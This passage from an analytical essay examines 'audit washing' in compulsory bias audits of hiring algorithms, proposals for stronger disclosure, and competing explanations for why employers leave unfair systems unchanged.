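Some critics think compulsory audits can do harm by certifying bad systems. Gerchick and colleagues use the term "audit washing" and give examples. One vendor said its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version didn't state how many applicants from each group the tool had assessed. An auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though demographic data were missing for most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

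The law makes this easy because, as Cen and Alur (2024) observe in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, its rules let the auditor decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer can also leave out a period of its history if it discloses the omission. Groves and others heard from auditors who had trouble obtaining the data they needed and who worried that less scrupulous people could pick favourable results. Even Eticas, a firm that sells software for complying with the law, lists data reliability and the choice of metrics among its problems in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025).

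If buyers, applicants and judges believe such certificates, an audit can leave them worse informed than they would be without one. It can also entrench the software further, because a hotel chain that has shown its board a pass mark will find it harder to argue next year that the software needs replacing.

Defenders of compulsory audits can reply that researchers exposed these weaknesses only because the law made employers publish. If the audits had been private, nobody outside the vendors could have recalculated the ratios or noticed the many identical results that several employers posted for one vendor's tools. On this view, the remedy is more disclosure and better access. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the city before using a tool, and the city to keep every audit in one public place. They would also let auditors run their own tests on a system through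 an interface that hides the vendor's model parameters. Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any tool that scores or ranks applicants, whatever weight the employer says it gives the result. They also suggest a minimum impact ratio, though they admit that any minimum would be somewhat arbitrary.

The reply is convincing about selective and careless audits. A public register would let people draw conclusions from a missing audit, if the law also covered every scoring tool. But more disclosure would give employers more reason to stay silent unless the penalties rose or the law protected those that published in good faith. It also would not address Narayanan's complaint that a tool can treat groups equally and still be useless.

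### Three explanations of inaction

An organisation may leave an unfair system unchanged because nobody knows it is unfair, because changing it would cost too much, or because nobody is required to check. Collingridge's dilemma combines the first two reasons. The third is a rival explanation that calls for a different remedy, because better forecasts and cheaper repairs will not help if a firm has no reason to check.

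Employers in New York often lacked data on applicants' demographic groups, and auditors couldn't always get what they asked for. Most of this ignorance was avoidable, though. If the auditors interviewed by Groves and others are right, low ratios turned up as soon as somebody calculated them. A large employer could have calculated the ratios at any time by asking applicants for their race and sex and counting the results.

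There is less evidence that change was too expensive, and no study in this group measured what a repair cost. Some employers stopped using their tools, which suggests that they could afford to, but employers that had dismissed their recruiters would have been less likely to stop, and nobody has counted them. Developers' complaints about deadlines do bear on the difficulty of change, but they concern competing demands on engineers' time during development rather than the entrenchment Collingridge had in mind.

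A missing obligation is the explanation that fits the most findings. Nearly all the employers that answered Wright and colleagues said the law didn't apply to them, and the agency enforcing it rarely challenged anyone. Yet some employers that did have a duty to audit paid for the audit and then hid the results. They had no obligation to act on the results, and the duty to publish them was too weakly enforced to make up for that. The Dutch student-grant agency behaved similarly for over a decade without any audit law.

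These explanations can also apply in sequence. A provider with no reason to check the ratings at the data stage will discover the fault late, if ever, and by then its customers may have built their hiring around the software. The lack of incentive then leads to a control problem, and a researcher who arrived in the fifth year would see only the expense of correcting the fault.

Much of this evidence is self-reported. The 23 employers that called themselves exempt had an obvious reason to do so, and the researchers had no power to check. Auditors saw results that nobody else has seen, but they sell audits, so they benefit if people think many tools are unfair. Developers who agree to an interview about fairness probably care about it more than their colleagues do. When they admit that they put a deadline ahead of fairness, they are fairly believable because the admission is unflattering. Their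 explanation deserves more caution, because it is easier to blame a deadline than to admit indifference.

The 26 developers' experience is also only a partial guide to hiring software, because they worked in fields such as telecommunications, finance, health care and computer vision, and none listed recruitment. Better evidence would come from dated company records that show when someone first reported a disparity, who saw the report, what a repair would have cost, and when a manager approved or refused it. None of these studies had such records.
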